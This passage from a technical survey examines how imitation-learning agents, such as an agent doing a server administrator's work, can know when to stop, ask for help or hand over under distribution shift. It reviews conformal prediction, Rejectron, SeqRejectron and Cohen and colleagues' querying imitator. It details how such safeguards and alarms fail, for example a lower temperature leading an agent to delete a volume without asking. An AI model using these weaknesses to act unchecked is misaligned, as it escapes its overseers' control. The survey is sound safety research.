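whatever the data do, even if an opponent chooses them. Over 10,000 steps, with α_1 also at 5%, the bound allows up to 596 misses, of which 500 come from the target and 96 from the time the method needs to adjust. The 96 is there because the formula covers errors in both directions. For misses alone, the same proof gives a limit of 506. Either way, any of the 500 or so could be irreversible.

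The guarantee is also easy to satisfy in useless ways. A program that ignored the situation and listed every command 95% of the time and none the other 5% would have the right long-run frequency. Gibbs and Candès's method does much better in practice. In forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, its coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, while a fixed α failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

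But a long run without misses makes the method less cautious. If routine work is easier than the calibration cases, 1,000 hits in a row raise α_t from 5% to 55%. If the company then moves to a new host, the agent could miss 58 times in a row before α_t fell below 0. A much lower target doesn't solve this, because the method still becomes more cautious only after a miss. With α at one in a million, a single miss would make the agent list every command for about a million steps.

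Later versions adapt faster or need fewer assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter stretches of time and doesn't require the size of the shift to be known in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier prediction errors as well as α_t, but its guarantee is still a long-run one. Online methods of this kind lose the guarantee for each individual step, according to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023).

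The update also requires the right answer after every step, which is the command the administrator would have typed. An agent that acts alone sees only what its own command did. If the administrator supplied the answer every time, the agent would have little left to do.

### When the administrator answers only sometimes

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, deal with missing answers in a method called ConformalDAgger. It adjusts the cut-off q directly, and only when the agent sees the demonstrator's action:

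q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t) · (err_t − α) if the agent sees the answer, and q_{t+1} = q_t otherwise.

Here p_t is the probability of seeing the answer at step t. If the agent sees one answer in ten, each one moves the cut-off ten times as far, so the average movement is the same as with full feedback. For a constant step size γ and scores between 0 and B, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most (B + γ/p)/(γT), where p is the smallest p_t. This bound holds on average over which answers the agent sees, so an unlucky run can be worse.

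Suppose the administrator checks a random 1% of the agent's commands, with B at 1 and the other settings as before. The bound then allows an average of 700 misses in 10,000 commands. One observed miss would raise the cut-off by 0.95, almost its whole range, and it would take about 1,900 commands without a miss to bring it back down. If the agent never sees an answer when it is confident, p_t is zero there and the theorem doesn't apply. The method therefore depends on checks that happen however confident the agent is, like the random questions that help against an ensemble's shared blind spots.

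In the main test of ConformalDAgger, a simulated robot learned to put a cup where an expert wanted it, and in one session the expert switched to a different place. The expert stepped in at random 20% of the time, and the robot could ask for more help. After the switch, the share of steps with expert help rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. A real robot that wiped lines off a whiteboard also asked for more help when its teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

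ConformalDAgger did best when the human had changed. When Zhao and colleagues instead moved the robot's starting position so that it met unfamiliar situations, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger had no earlier evidence of error in those situations to learn from. The method also assumes that the human answers every question and that misplacing the cup does no lasting harm.

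### Shifts the agent causes

An agent's own actions can break exchangeability even if nobody changes the servers or the company's policies. KnowNo, the robot planner that treats a whole task as one case, avoids this problem up to its first mistake. But when an agent retrains on the answers to its questions, its behaviour and scores change, and soon so do the situations it encounters. A cut-off calibrated for the old version may be wrong for the new one, and recalibrating changes the agent's behaviour again.

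*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this by widening the safety margin before each update. The method assumes that changing the policy by a given amount can raise the score by at most β times that amount. If the policy changes by at most 0.01 and β is 5, the cut-off rises by 0.05. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset for a robot's controllers.

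This assumption is reasonable for a vehicle whose path changes slightly when its steering does. It is much less reasonable at a command line, where one extra character can make a command delete a disk instead of a folder. Any β large enough to allow for that would make the agent ask about everything.

Other people also react to the agent. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a vehicle that becomes more cautious after calibration. The drivers around it then behave differently, perhaps by pulling into the larger gaps it leaves, so the calibration is out of date as soon as the vehicle uses it. The paper looks for a margin at which this process settles, so that the margin is calibrated for the behaviour it provokes.

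Reweighting can help here too. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers feedback covariate shift, in which the situations a system meets next depend on the data it learned from. For two versions of the same agent, the weight of a whole recorded run is the product, over all its steps, of the new version's probability for the command divided by the old version's. The probabilities of the servers' responses cancel because the servers respond to a given command in the same way whichever version typed it.

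Over a long task these products become extreme. If the new version is 1% more likely to type each of the 1,000 commands in a run, that run's weight is about 21,000. A few runs would soon carry nearly all the weight, and the agent would again be certifying miss rates of 9%.

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need any of these ratios, because its bound holds whatever caused the shift. *CAS* (2026) uses it for this reason in a search agent whose policy keeps changing. The guarantee again applies only to long-run frequency.

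### How much coverage language models lost in 2026

Guarantees can fail even when the questions, the right answers and the trained model all stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) changed only the settings used to run eight small language models. These were quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how much of the probability goes to the model's top choices. Companies change both for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.

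On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the target was 90% coverage. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings and 63.9% when they differed. With the worst mismatch for each model, it averaged 50.8%. In all these tests, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a low temperature of 0.5.

Lowering the temperature can stop an agent from asking even when it has learned nothing new. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model assigns 80% probability to deleting a volume and 20% to keeping it. The agent considers every option with a probability of at least 10%, and asks if there is more than one. Here both options qualify, so it asks. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 94% and 6%. Only deletion now qualifies, so the agent deletes the volume without asking.

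The loss of coverage under mismatched settings varied a lot. Coverage averaged 82.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but stayed within a few points of the target on a dataset of phone commands. On DBpedia-14, a text-sorting task, some models fell below 80% while others exceeded 90%. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicted the loss.

A company that controls its settings can easily repair this kind of shift by recalibrating whenever they change. If it doesn't know which settings will apply, it can calibrate for each combination and use the most cautious cut-off. This restored the target in nearly every test but produced larger sets. Repair is difficult when a company rents its model from a provider and doesn't hear about the change.

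Coverage can also fall when a model sees other agents' answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that it fell from 90% to 74% when language models saw unanimous wrong answers from other agents.

Both results concern coverage. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate among the cases where a model acted, which matters more for an agent. They had two small versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, choose from lists of options. The tests included unfamiliar subjects, changes in how often each answer was right, and reworded options. Nine changed environments and three training runs gave 27 tests per model, each with a target error rate of 10%.

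| Rule for acting | Model size | Acting rate | Error rate when acting | Tests above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has one option | 0.6 billion | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Conformal set has one option | 4 billion | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 0.6 billion | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 4 billion | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
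| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 0.6 billion | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 billion | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The first rule, KnowNo's, did worst, partly because conformal coverage does not guarantee a low error rate among the actions the agent takes on its own. The second rule predicts errors from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options, then sets its threshold on cases with known answers, some from two other changed tasks. The full method adds more signals and stricter thresholds for unfamiliar inputs, with no consistent benefit. None of these rules has a guarantee under a new kind of shift. The 27 tests also reuse the same questions, so the counts are only a rough comparison.

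With a target error rate of 5%, the full method acted on 0.0% of changed cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. There were too few calibration cases to certify such a low error rate. On two tasks with many options, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong between 30% and 60% of the time. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that any choice was a mistake, the full method abstained only about 40% of the time with either model.

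The study also tested alarms that watch the stream of decisions for signs of change. The best ones detected new subjects in at least 97% of streams, after an average of 2 to 13 decisions. When only the frequencies of the right answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on the inputs almost never went off. Alarms that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of these changes, after about 36 decisions. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm usually helped, but on MMLU, an older set of exam questions, the larger model still exceeded the 10% target in 84% of streams. An administrator's agent with the same alarms could type a dozen commands on a new host before an alarm went off, and a single deletion among them could lose the company's data.

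## Can an agent learn to stop before an unfamiliar environment misleads it?

Conformal guarantees weaken as conditions change, but the guarantee of El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free strategy does not. The agent acts only where all the candidate rules consistent with its recordings agree, so it makes no mistakes, even on a new host, as long as one candidate is exactly right about the administrator. If each whole run counts as one case, their counting argument requires about 11 million recorded runs for 2^20 candidates (about a million) to keep the agent from stopping in more than 6.7% of runs on familiar servers. The number of recordings required grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the strategy is impractical for a neural network, which can represent far more rules.

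An agent can manage with far fewer recordings if it tolerates some errors and has seen something of the new environment in advance.

### Unlabelled cases from the new environment

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, developed this idea for single yes-or-no decisions and called it PQ learning. P is the distribution of situations in the old environment and Q the distribution in the new one. The learner gets cases from P with the right answers and cases from Q without them. It returns a rule for answering and a set of situations in which to use that rule. For a tolerance ε, it must meet two conditions with high probability:

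- On cases from P, it abstains at most a share ε of the time.
- On cases from Q, it acts and is wrong at most a share ε of the time.

P and Q can differ in any way, even if an opponent chooses Q, as long as the right answer in each situation stays the same. A company policy that changed what the administrator does on the same screen would break this condition.

The limit on how often the learner abstains applies only in the old environment, because the new one may have nothing in common with it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the abstention rate on the new distribution, Q, is at most the rate on the old distribution, P, plus the total variation distance between them. If P and Q do not overlap, the learner may therefore abstain every time.

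The unlabelled cases matter because a rule that is almost always right on P can still be wrong on every case from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 and was then used on patients with COVID-19. Each new scan might look normal by itself, but a cluster of similar scans would be suspicious if the training data had no such cluster.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

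1. Fit a rule h to the labelled cases.
2. Look for another candidate that matches h on every labelled case but differs from it on more than a share ε of the new cases, counting only those where the agent would still act.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true rule matches h on the labelled cases. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new cases where the agent still acts, the true rule would pass the test in step 2 and the search would continue. So when the search ends, the error on the new cases is at most ε, even though nobody knows which candidate is true. Rejectron also never abstains on a labelled case, which keeps abstention rare on fresh cases from P.

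With n cases of each kind, both rates shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. For 2^20 candidates, d is at most 20. Ordinary learning without a shift achieves d/n, so halving the error takes about twice as many cases. Under a shift it takes about four times as many, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general.

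One experiment tested the idea on handwritten letters. Each system was trained on eight lower-case letters, then tested on one set that also contained capitals and another that contained thousands of near-copies of images an earlier classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing any new cases, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but a reported 77% on the set with near-copies. A simplified relative of Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell training images from new ones, and abstained on images that clearly looked new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either set and seldom abstained on ordinary letters.

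As the paper suggests, an image filter can run such a check at the end of the day and flag doubtful images then. But an agent that deletes data needs the unlabelled cases before it starts work. A company unsure which of several hosts it will use can prepare for all of them by pooling their cases. For nine hosts, the tolerance has to be a tenth as large, which takes about 100 times as many cases.

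The search in step 2 can be very slow. Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice algorithm replaces it with an easier task. It groups the cases by the answer h gives, then trains classifiers within each group to separate new cases from old. But even this task is hard for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that the difficulty remains even if the learner only has to accept or reject the new environment as a whole. They also found an efficient method for halfspaces, but before the learner sees the new environment, it must be able to ask for the right answers to cases it chooses. An imitator would have to ask the administrator about situations it invented.

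### From single decisions to whole runs

Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to agents that take many steps. Their learner has two sets of recordings from the same demonstrator. Those from the old environment show each situation and the action taken, while those from the new environment show only the situations. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop, and has to keep two quantities small:

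- The stopping rate is the share of runs in the old environment in which the agent stops before the end.
- The stopped regret is the agent's expected cost in the new environment up to the point where it stops, minus the demonstrator's expected cost with the same stopping rule.

An agent that always stopped would have no regret but a stopping rate of 100%.

One could run Rejectron separately for each step of the task, but the chances of error add up, so each step of an H-step task can have only 1/H of the total tolerance. The number of recorded runs needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, and therefore with H². A task of 1,000 commands would need about a million times as many recorded runs as a single decision.

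Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by checking the whole run up to the current step. It starts from the version space, the set of all candidate policies that match all the demonstrator's recorded actions. It picks one of these as the base policy, which the agent follows, and a small group of others as validators. The agent stops the first time any validator would take a different action from the base policy.

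Using the whole version space as validators would reproduce the error-free strategy, which needs an enormous number of recordings. But with too few validators, the base policy might depart from what the demonstrator would do before any validator disagreed.

### Why a few validators are enough

Suppose K validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies. On any run, each has a first step at which it would disagree with the base policy. The validators fail only if the challenger disagrees strictly before all of them. Since the K + 1 policies are interchangeable, each is equally likely to disagree strictly before all the others, so the chance of failure is at most 1/(K + 1). With nine validators, it is at most 10%. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

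The demonstrator's true policy is not a random draw, though. Goel and colleagues therefore set up a game in which an opponent picks a policy and scores the share of observed runs in the new environment on which the validators miss it. Whatever distribution the opponent draws from, the learner can limit the expected score to 1/(K + 1) by drawing its validators from the same one. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single way of drawing validators guarantees the same limit against every policy in the version space, including the true one.

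The full guarantee applies to demonstrators who always do the same thing in the same situation. Let m be the number of recorded runs with actions, n the number of observed runs without them, |Π| the number of candidate policies and C the largest possible cost of a run. The learner also chooses η, the share of observed runs on which the validators may react too late. With probability at least 1 − δ,

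stopping rate ≤ 2Z/m, and

stopped regret ≤ C · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ). (This leaves out a small term that more computation can shrink towards zero.)

In an example with 2^20 candidates, δ = 5% and η = 10%, a set of 20 validators reacts too late on less than 5% of the observed runs on average. The chance that a particular set reacts too late on more than 10% of them is therefore below one half. The algorithm combines seven such sets, for a total of 140 validators, and the chance that all seven exceed 10% is below 1%. Z is then about 1,959. With about 58,200 runs of each kind, the stopping rate is at most 6.7% and the regret is at most 0.28 of the maximum cost.

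The proof bounds the regret by limiting the chance that, before stopping, the agent does something the demonstrator would not have done, and assuming the maximum loss whenever that happens. A 28% limit on that chance is far too high if the action might be deleting the company's database, though the true chance could be much lower. Reducing the regret bound by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many runs. Reducing it to one millionth of the maximum loss would take about 5 quadrillion observed runs on the new host.

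For a million candidates and a target that strict, the error-free strategy needs much less data, only its 11 million recorded runs and none from the new host. SeqRejectron's advantage is that its requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it suits large models and modest targets, but avoiding catastrophe with a large model requires a strict target.

### Demonstrators who vary their choices

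A rule that stops at any disagreement does not suit an administrator whose choices vary, as they do with old log files. One candidate might put the split between compressing and archiving at 50–50 and another at 60–40, and neither would be alarming. Goel and colleagues therefore measure the size of each disagreement with the squared Hellinger distance. For two policies that give probabilities p(a) and q(a) to each action a, it is

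1 − Σ_a √(p(a) · q(a)).

The distance is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they have no action in common. The agent adds it up over the run for each validator and stops when any total exceeds a threshold θ. The disagreement about log files adds about 0.005 each time, so with θ at 0.1 the agent would stop at the twentieth such choice. If the base policy assigns 99% probability to deleting a volume and a validator assigns 99% to keeping it, the total rises by 0.8 and the agent stops immediately.

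Variable demonstrators also require more data. Goel and colleagues prove that keeping both the stopping rate and the regret below ε can take a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/ε³, even for a single decision. In their hard example, the new environment consists of situations that made up only about 2ε of the old one. The demonstrator's preference between two actions in these situations is so slight that detecting it takes about 1/ε² observations of each situation. Because the situations are rare, collecting that many observations takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a demonstrator who never varies. Their guarantee for their own algorithm can require as many as 1/ε⁵ cases, and whether that gap can be closed is unknown.

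### When no candidate is exactly right

All these bounds assume realizability. Goel and colleagues also consider what happens without it, again for demonstrators who do not vary. Let Δ be the chance that the best candidate departs from the demonstrator at some point in a run, in whichever environment makes this more likely. Even with unlimited recordings, their bounds on the stopping rate and the regret (as a share of the maximum cost) are on the order of √Δ. If the best candidate departs from the demonstrator in one run in 10,000, the bounds are about one in 100.

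This loss is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show for single decisions that if the best candidate has an error rate of η in both environments, no method can guarantee that the error rate in the new environment and the abstention rate in the old one both stay below √(η/8). If η is one in a million, that limit is about one in 2,800. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a bound that counts the best candidate's error in the new environment once but multiplies its error in the old one by a factor greater than 1.

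The same analysis covers recordings from two people, such as one administrator on the old servers and another on the new host. The bounds then depend on whether a single candidate can match the first person in the old environment and the second in the new one.

### Handing over in the middle of a task

Stopped regret excludes costs incurred after the agent stops. If the agent disconnects a disk and then stops, the cost of leaving it disconnected does not count. Goel and colleagues therefore also define switched regret, for which the demonstrator takes over when the agent stops. It is the expected cost of the whole run, including the agent's part, minus the expected cost if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

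If the agent has done only what the administrator would have done, the administrator takes over the task in the state they would have reached themselves. For a demonstrator who never varies, the chance of an earlier departure therefore also limits switched regret, and the bound of 0.28 still holds. For variable demonstrators, the Hellinger distance between the combined run and the demonstrator's own run stays at the value it had reached by the handover.

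This measure assumes that the demonstrator takes over immediately and acts as usual, so it doesn't establish whether stopping is harmless when nobody takes over.

### A test with a lunar lander

Goel and colleagues tested the handover version on LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The agent learned from 30 recorded landings without wind. It also had observations, but not actions, from 30 landings in which a steady wind pushed the lander to the right and the starting push was stronger. The team repeated this 20 times with three validators.

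With θ at 2, the agent almost never handed over without wind but often did in the wind, and the handovers reduced the cost compared with an imitator that never stopped. As θ rose, handovers became rarer and the cost approached that of the imitator alone. Adding validators made the agent hand over more often, but the effect soon levelled off.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment barely tests the theorem. To save computation, Goel and colleagues replaced the game between learner and opponent with a simpler search for policies that fit the recordings and disagreed most with the base policy in the wind. The threshold was also too loose for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, because with θ at 2 it limits the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's and the demonstrator's runs to 3(θ + η), which is more than 6, and that distance never exceeds 1. The demonstrator was a program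 tuned to land in the wind, so every handover went to a very capable pilot.

### What the agent has to see first

The guarantee applies only to the environment that the observed runs came from, so the administrator must already have worked on a new host many times before the agent starts there. Goel and colleagues have in mind settings like driving, where dashcam footage from a new city is plentiful but doesn't show how the drivers steered. On a server, recording commands is usually no harder than recording screens. A company that had both could train the agent directly on the new host and would have less need for a method that handles missing actions.

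An unforeseen change is harder to handle because no one has observed the demonstrator in it. The same is true of rare situations. If a dangerous screen appears in one run in a million, it probably won't occur in 58,200 observed runs, in which case the algorithm has no basis for choosing validators that would disagree there. The agent might still stop, since the validators may happen to disagree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

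The agent may also stop too often to be useful in the new environment. With the numbers above, the bound on its stopping rate on the new host is about 32% plus the total variation distance between the demonstrator's runs in the two environments. That distance covers whole runs, so small differences accumulate. If each screen on the new host has an independent 1% chance of showing something that never appeared on the old servers, the distance for a run of 1,000 screens is more than 99.99%. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out the agent stopping in every run, perhaps on the first screen.

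### Adapting instead of stopping

A drone hit by a sudden gust can't simply stop. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the imitator on course instead. It builds on *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025), which separates changes caused by the imitator's own errors from those caused by disturbances or a faulty model of the machine.

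To limit the imitator's own errors, the method trains it to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with small changes in the situation. To handle disturbances, a controller predicts the drone's next state from a known model of its motion, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts its commands to cancel the difference. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan add to this training by requiring the imitator to match the demonstrator throughout a region around the recorded paths and penalizing it if a disturbance could push it into an unsafe area.

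In simulation, a drone learned to fly in a circle from ten demonstrations. Part of the circle ran along the edge of a forbidden area. The basic imitator followed the circle in calm conditions but drifted off it under disturbance, and the controller brought it closer to the intended path. The drone entered the forbidden area in all three cases. Only the full method kept the drone out, by steering it off the demonstrated path near the edge.

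Someone therefore had to specify the forbidden area, which gives up part of imitation's appeal. The method also needs a good model of the drone's normal motion and a limit on how far disturbances can push it. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose that limit by trial instead of deriving it. These requirements are reasonable for a drone, where a slightly stronger wind calls for a slightly larger correction. But an agent on a new host has no comparable model of what its commands will do, and if it deletes a database that has no backup, no later correction can restore it.

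## Can an imitator start out ignorant and still keep disasters unlikely?

Goel and colleagues' agent needs recordings from the old environment and observations from the new one before it starts work. The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* starts without either and learns while it acts, in a world that never resets. It has no separate training period, so it can keep asking the demonstrator for help for as long as it runs, though it asks less often over time.

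The imitator needs a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action after any history of events. The list can be infinite and could, for example, contain every program that computes these probabilities in linear time. Each model has a starting weight, which can be larger for shorter programs, and the weights add up to 1. The theorems assume realizability, meaning that one model on the list matches the demonstrator exactly. The demonstrator's choices can still vary, because the models give probabilities rather than fixed answers.

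### Acting on the lowest probability

At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It sorts the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities often add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.
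4. After a query, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

When the imitator acts alone the weights stay the same, because its own choices are no evidence about the demonstrator.

Suppose the administrator's imitator has three models of what to do with an old volume.

| Model | Weight | Archive | Delete |
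|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 100% | 0% |

With α at 0.2, the imitator keeps A and B but drops C, which has 10% of the total weight and would need at least 20%. The lowest probabilities from A and B are 70% for archiving and 10% for deleting, so the imitator asks the administrator with the remaining 20%. With α at 0.05, it also keeps C, which gives deleting a probability of zero. The imitator therefore won't delete the volume on its own. It archives with probability 70% and asks with probability 30%. If it asks and the administrator deletes the volume, C's weight falls to zero, and A and B end up with 40% and 60%.

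This rule also avoids the needless questions about old log files. When every kept model gives the same even split, the lowest probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never asks.

### Fewer questions, closer imitation

Let w be the starting weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions and θ_t the probability of a query at step t. The first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over an endless run:

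E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, the query probability has to shrink towards zero, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. If it saw the demonstrator's choice at every step, the wrong models would soon lose weight wherever the kept models disagreed, and Cohen and colleagues show that the sum of θ_t² would be finite. But it sees that choice only with probability θ_t, which adds the third factor.

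Rarely asking the demonstrator is no use if the imitator has dropped the true model. The second theorem shows that the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which never rises on average when the demonstrator supplies the answers. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares such a quantity to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that the price ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, since otherwise buying now and selling at that price would make a profit on average. The imitator can drop the true model only if that model's weight falls from w to α, which would multiply the reciprocal by w/α.

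The third theorem follows from the first two. While the true model is in the kept set, the lowest probability for each action can't exceed the true one. Over all actions, the gaps between the two add up to the leftover probability θ_t, so the imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's as it asks questions less often. Given that the true model stays in the set throughout, the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w).

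The fourth theorem compares whole runs of t steps. Given again that the true model stays in the set, the KL divergence from the imitator's runs to the demonstrator's is at most

s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

This grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. The total can keep growing, so someone who watched for long enough might still tell the imitator from the demonstrator. The direction of the comparison is useful for safety because a finite bound means the imitator has no chance of doing anything the demonstrator never would. There may still be things that only the demonstrator would do.

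Comparing whole runs requires a further assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An action must have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator must behave the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. A colleague who double-checks the agent's commands but not the administrator's would violate this assumption, although in a helpful way. An attacker who targets only the agent would also violate it.

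### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, each feature has a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 of being "yes". This gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models, all with the same starting weight. A client quits if some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely as the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant doesn't have one.

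With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator begins by keeping every model. The only recommendation to which they all give a positive probability is "yes" to all four features. The lowest probability any of them gives it is 1/81, so the imitator asks about nearly 99% of the first requests. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it never lost a client and made an average of 487 queries per run, or about 1.5% of steps. In five steps out of eight, no client wants a restaurant, so the query rate among actual requests was about 4%.

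The imitator stayed cautious for a long time. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models gave one recommendation for the second client probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the leading model gave it 22%. The imitator used the lowest, 11%, which came from a model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

The simulation simplified the problem. The true demonstrator was guaranteed to be on the list, and the twelve features were independent, so a computer could track half a million models with little computation. The simulation did not include an ordinary imitator for comparison. None of the twenty runs lost a client, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 14% of runs.

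The first theorem does not come close to explaining the low query rate. There are 17 possible actions (16 recommendations plus doing nothing), so s, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. No probability exceeds 1, so that sum could never exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run. Cohen and colleagues also derive a limit of s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) on the expected number of queries in t steps, which here is about 6 × 10¹⁹. The theorem guarantees that queries eventually become rare, but this limit is lower than the number of steps only after more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

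The second theorem does much better. It limits the chance of ever dropping the true model to about five in a billion.

### Events that are rare for the demonstrator

The fifth theorem is the one that concerns disasters. Let q be the probability that the demonstrator would cause some bad event within t steps, and p the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the kept set. The proof shows that

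q ≥ p · exp(−(s · t² / p)^(1/3)).

If q is extremely small, p must be small too. The published theorem solves this for p. It doesn't depend on how bad the event is, unlike earlier results that assume a known maximum loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that people accept one-in-ten risks of ordinary trouble but keep the risk of devastating events below 1%. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore be much more worrying than a rise from 1% to 2%, and a bounded loss doesn't capture this difference.

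The theorem helps only when q is extremely small. With 1,000 steps and an s of 10⁶, setting p to 1 gives q = e^(−10,000), or about one in 10^4,343. If an event is more likely than that, the theorem does not rule out the imitator causing it with certainty. Bringing p down to 1% requires q to be below about e^(−46,420).

Even an s of 10⁶ depends on optimistic assumptions, something like two possible actions, a true model that starts with half the total weight, and an α of 1/20. With these settings, the second theorem allows a 10% chance that the imitator drops the true model. The fifth theorem doesn't cover that case, so the 10% has to be added to p, and we can't guarantee a risk below 10% for any event. Reducing α by a factor of ten cuts the 10% to 1% but multiplies s by 1,000.

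For short runs, a step within the proof gives a better bound than the theorem. While the true model is in the kept set, the imitator takes any action with a probability of at most 1 + θ_t times the demonstrator's. In the example above, with α at 0.2 and A as the true model, the imitator deletes the volume on its own with probability 10%, and the administrator does it in answer to a query with probability 2%. The total is 12%, compared with 10% for the administrator alone. Since θ_t is at most 1, the probability at most doubles at each step, so

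p ≤ 2^t · q.

After 1,000 steps, the doubling bound is informative only if q is below about e^(−693). With s at 10⁶, the fifth theorem doesn't improve on the doubling bound until about 3 million steps. But neither is much use for realistic risks. The doubling bound allows an event with a chance of one in a billion to become certain within 30 steps.

The imitator would usually do far better than these worst cases. Its probability exceeds the demonstrator's only when no kept model gives the action a much lower probability than the true one. If α is 0.05 in the same example, the imitator never deletes on its own, and the total falls to 3%, all from the administrator's own answers.

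The bound is also much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. If q is zero, so is p, however long the run. The only remaining risk is that the imitator drops the true model, so the chance that it ever causes the event is at most α/w. At the travel agency, this covers the client who always wants a Michelin star, with a risk of about five in a billion over the whole run. It doesn't cover a client who quits because the mix of restaurants has gradually changed, since that could happen with the demonstrator too.

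This is the most useful guarantee here for a safeguard, but it requires a probability of exactly zero, which is hard for a person to meet. The administrator might never choose to delete the company's archive but still have a tiny chance of typing the wrong name late at night. The true model then gives the deletion a positive probability, and only the doubling bound applies.

### The weight of the truth

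All these numbers depend on w, the true model's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody can calculate w without already knowing which model is true, and they offer no general way to estimate it. Setting α too high may cause the imitator to drop the true model, while setting it too low makes the imitator ask for help for longer.

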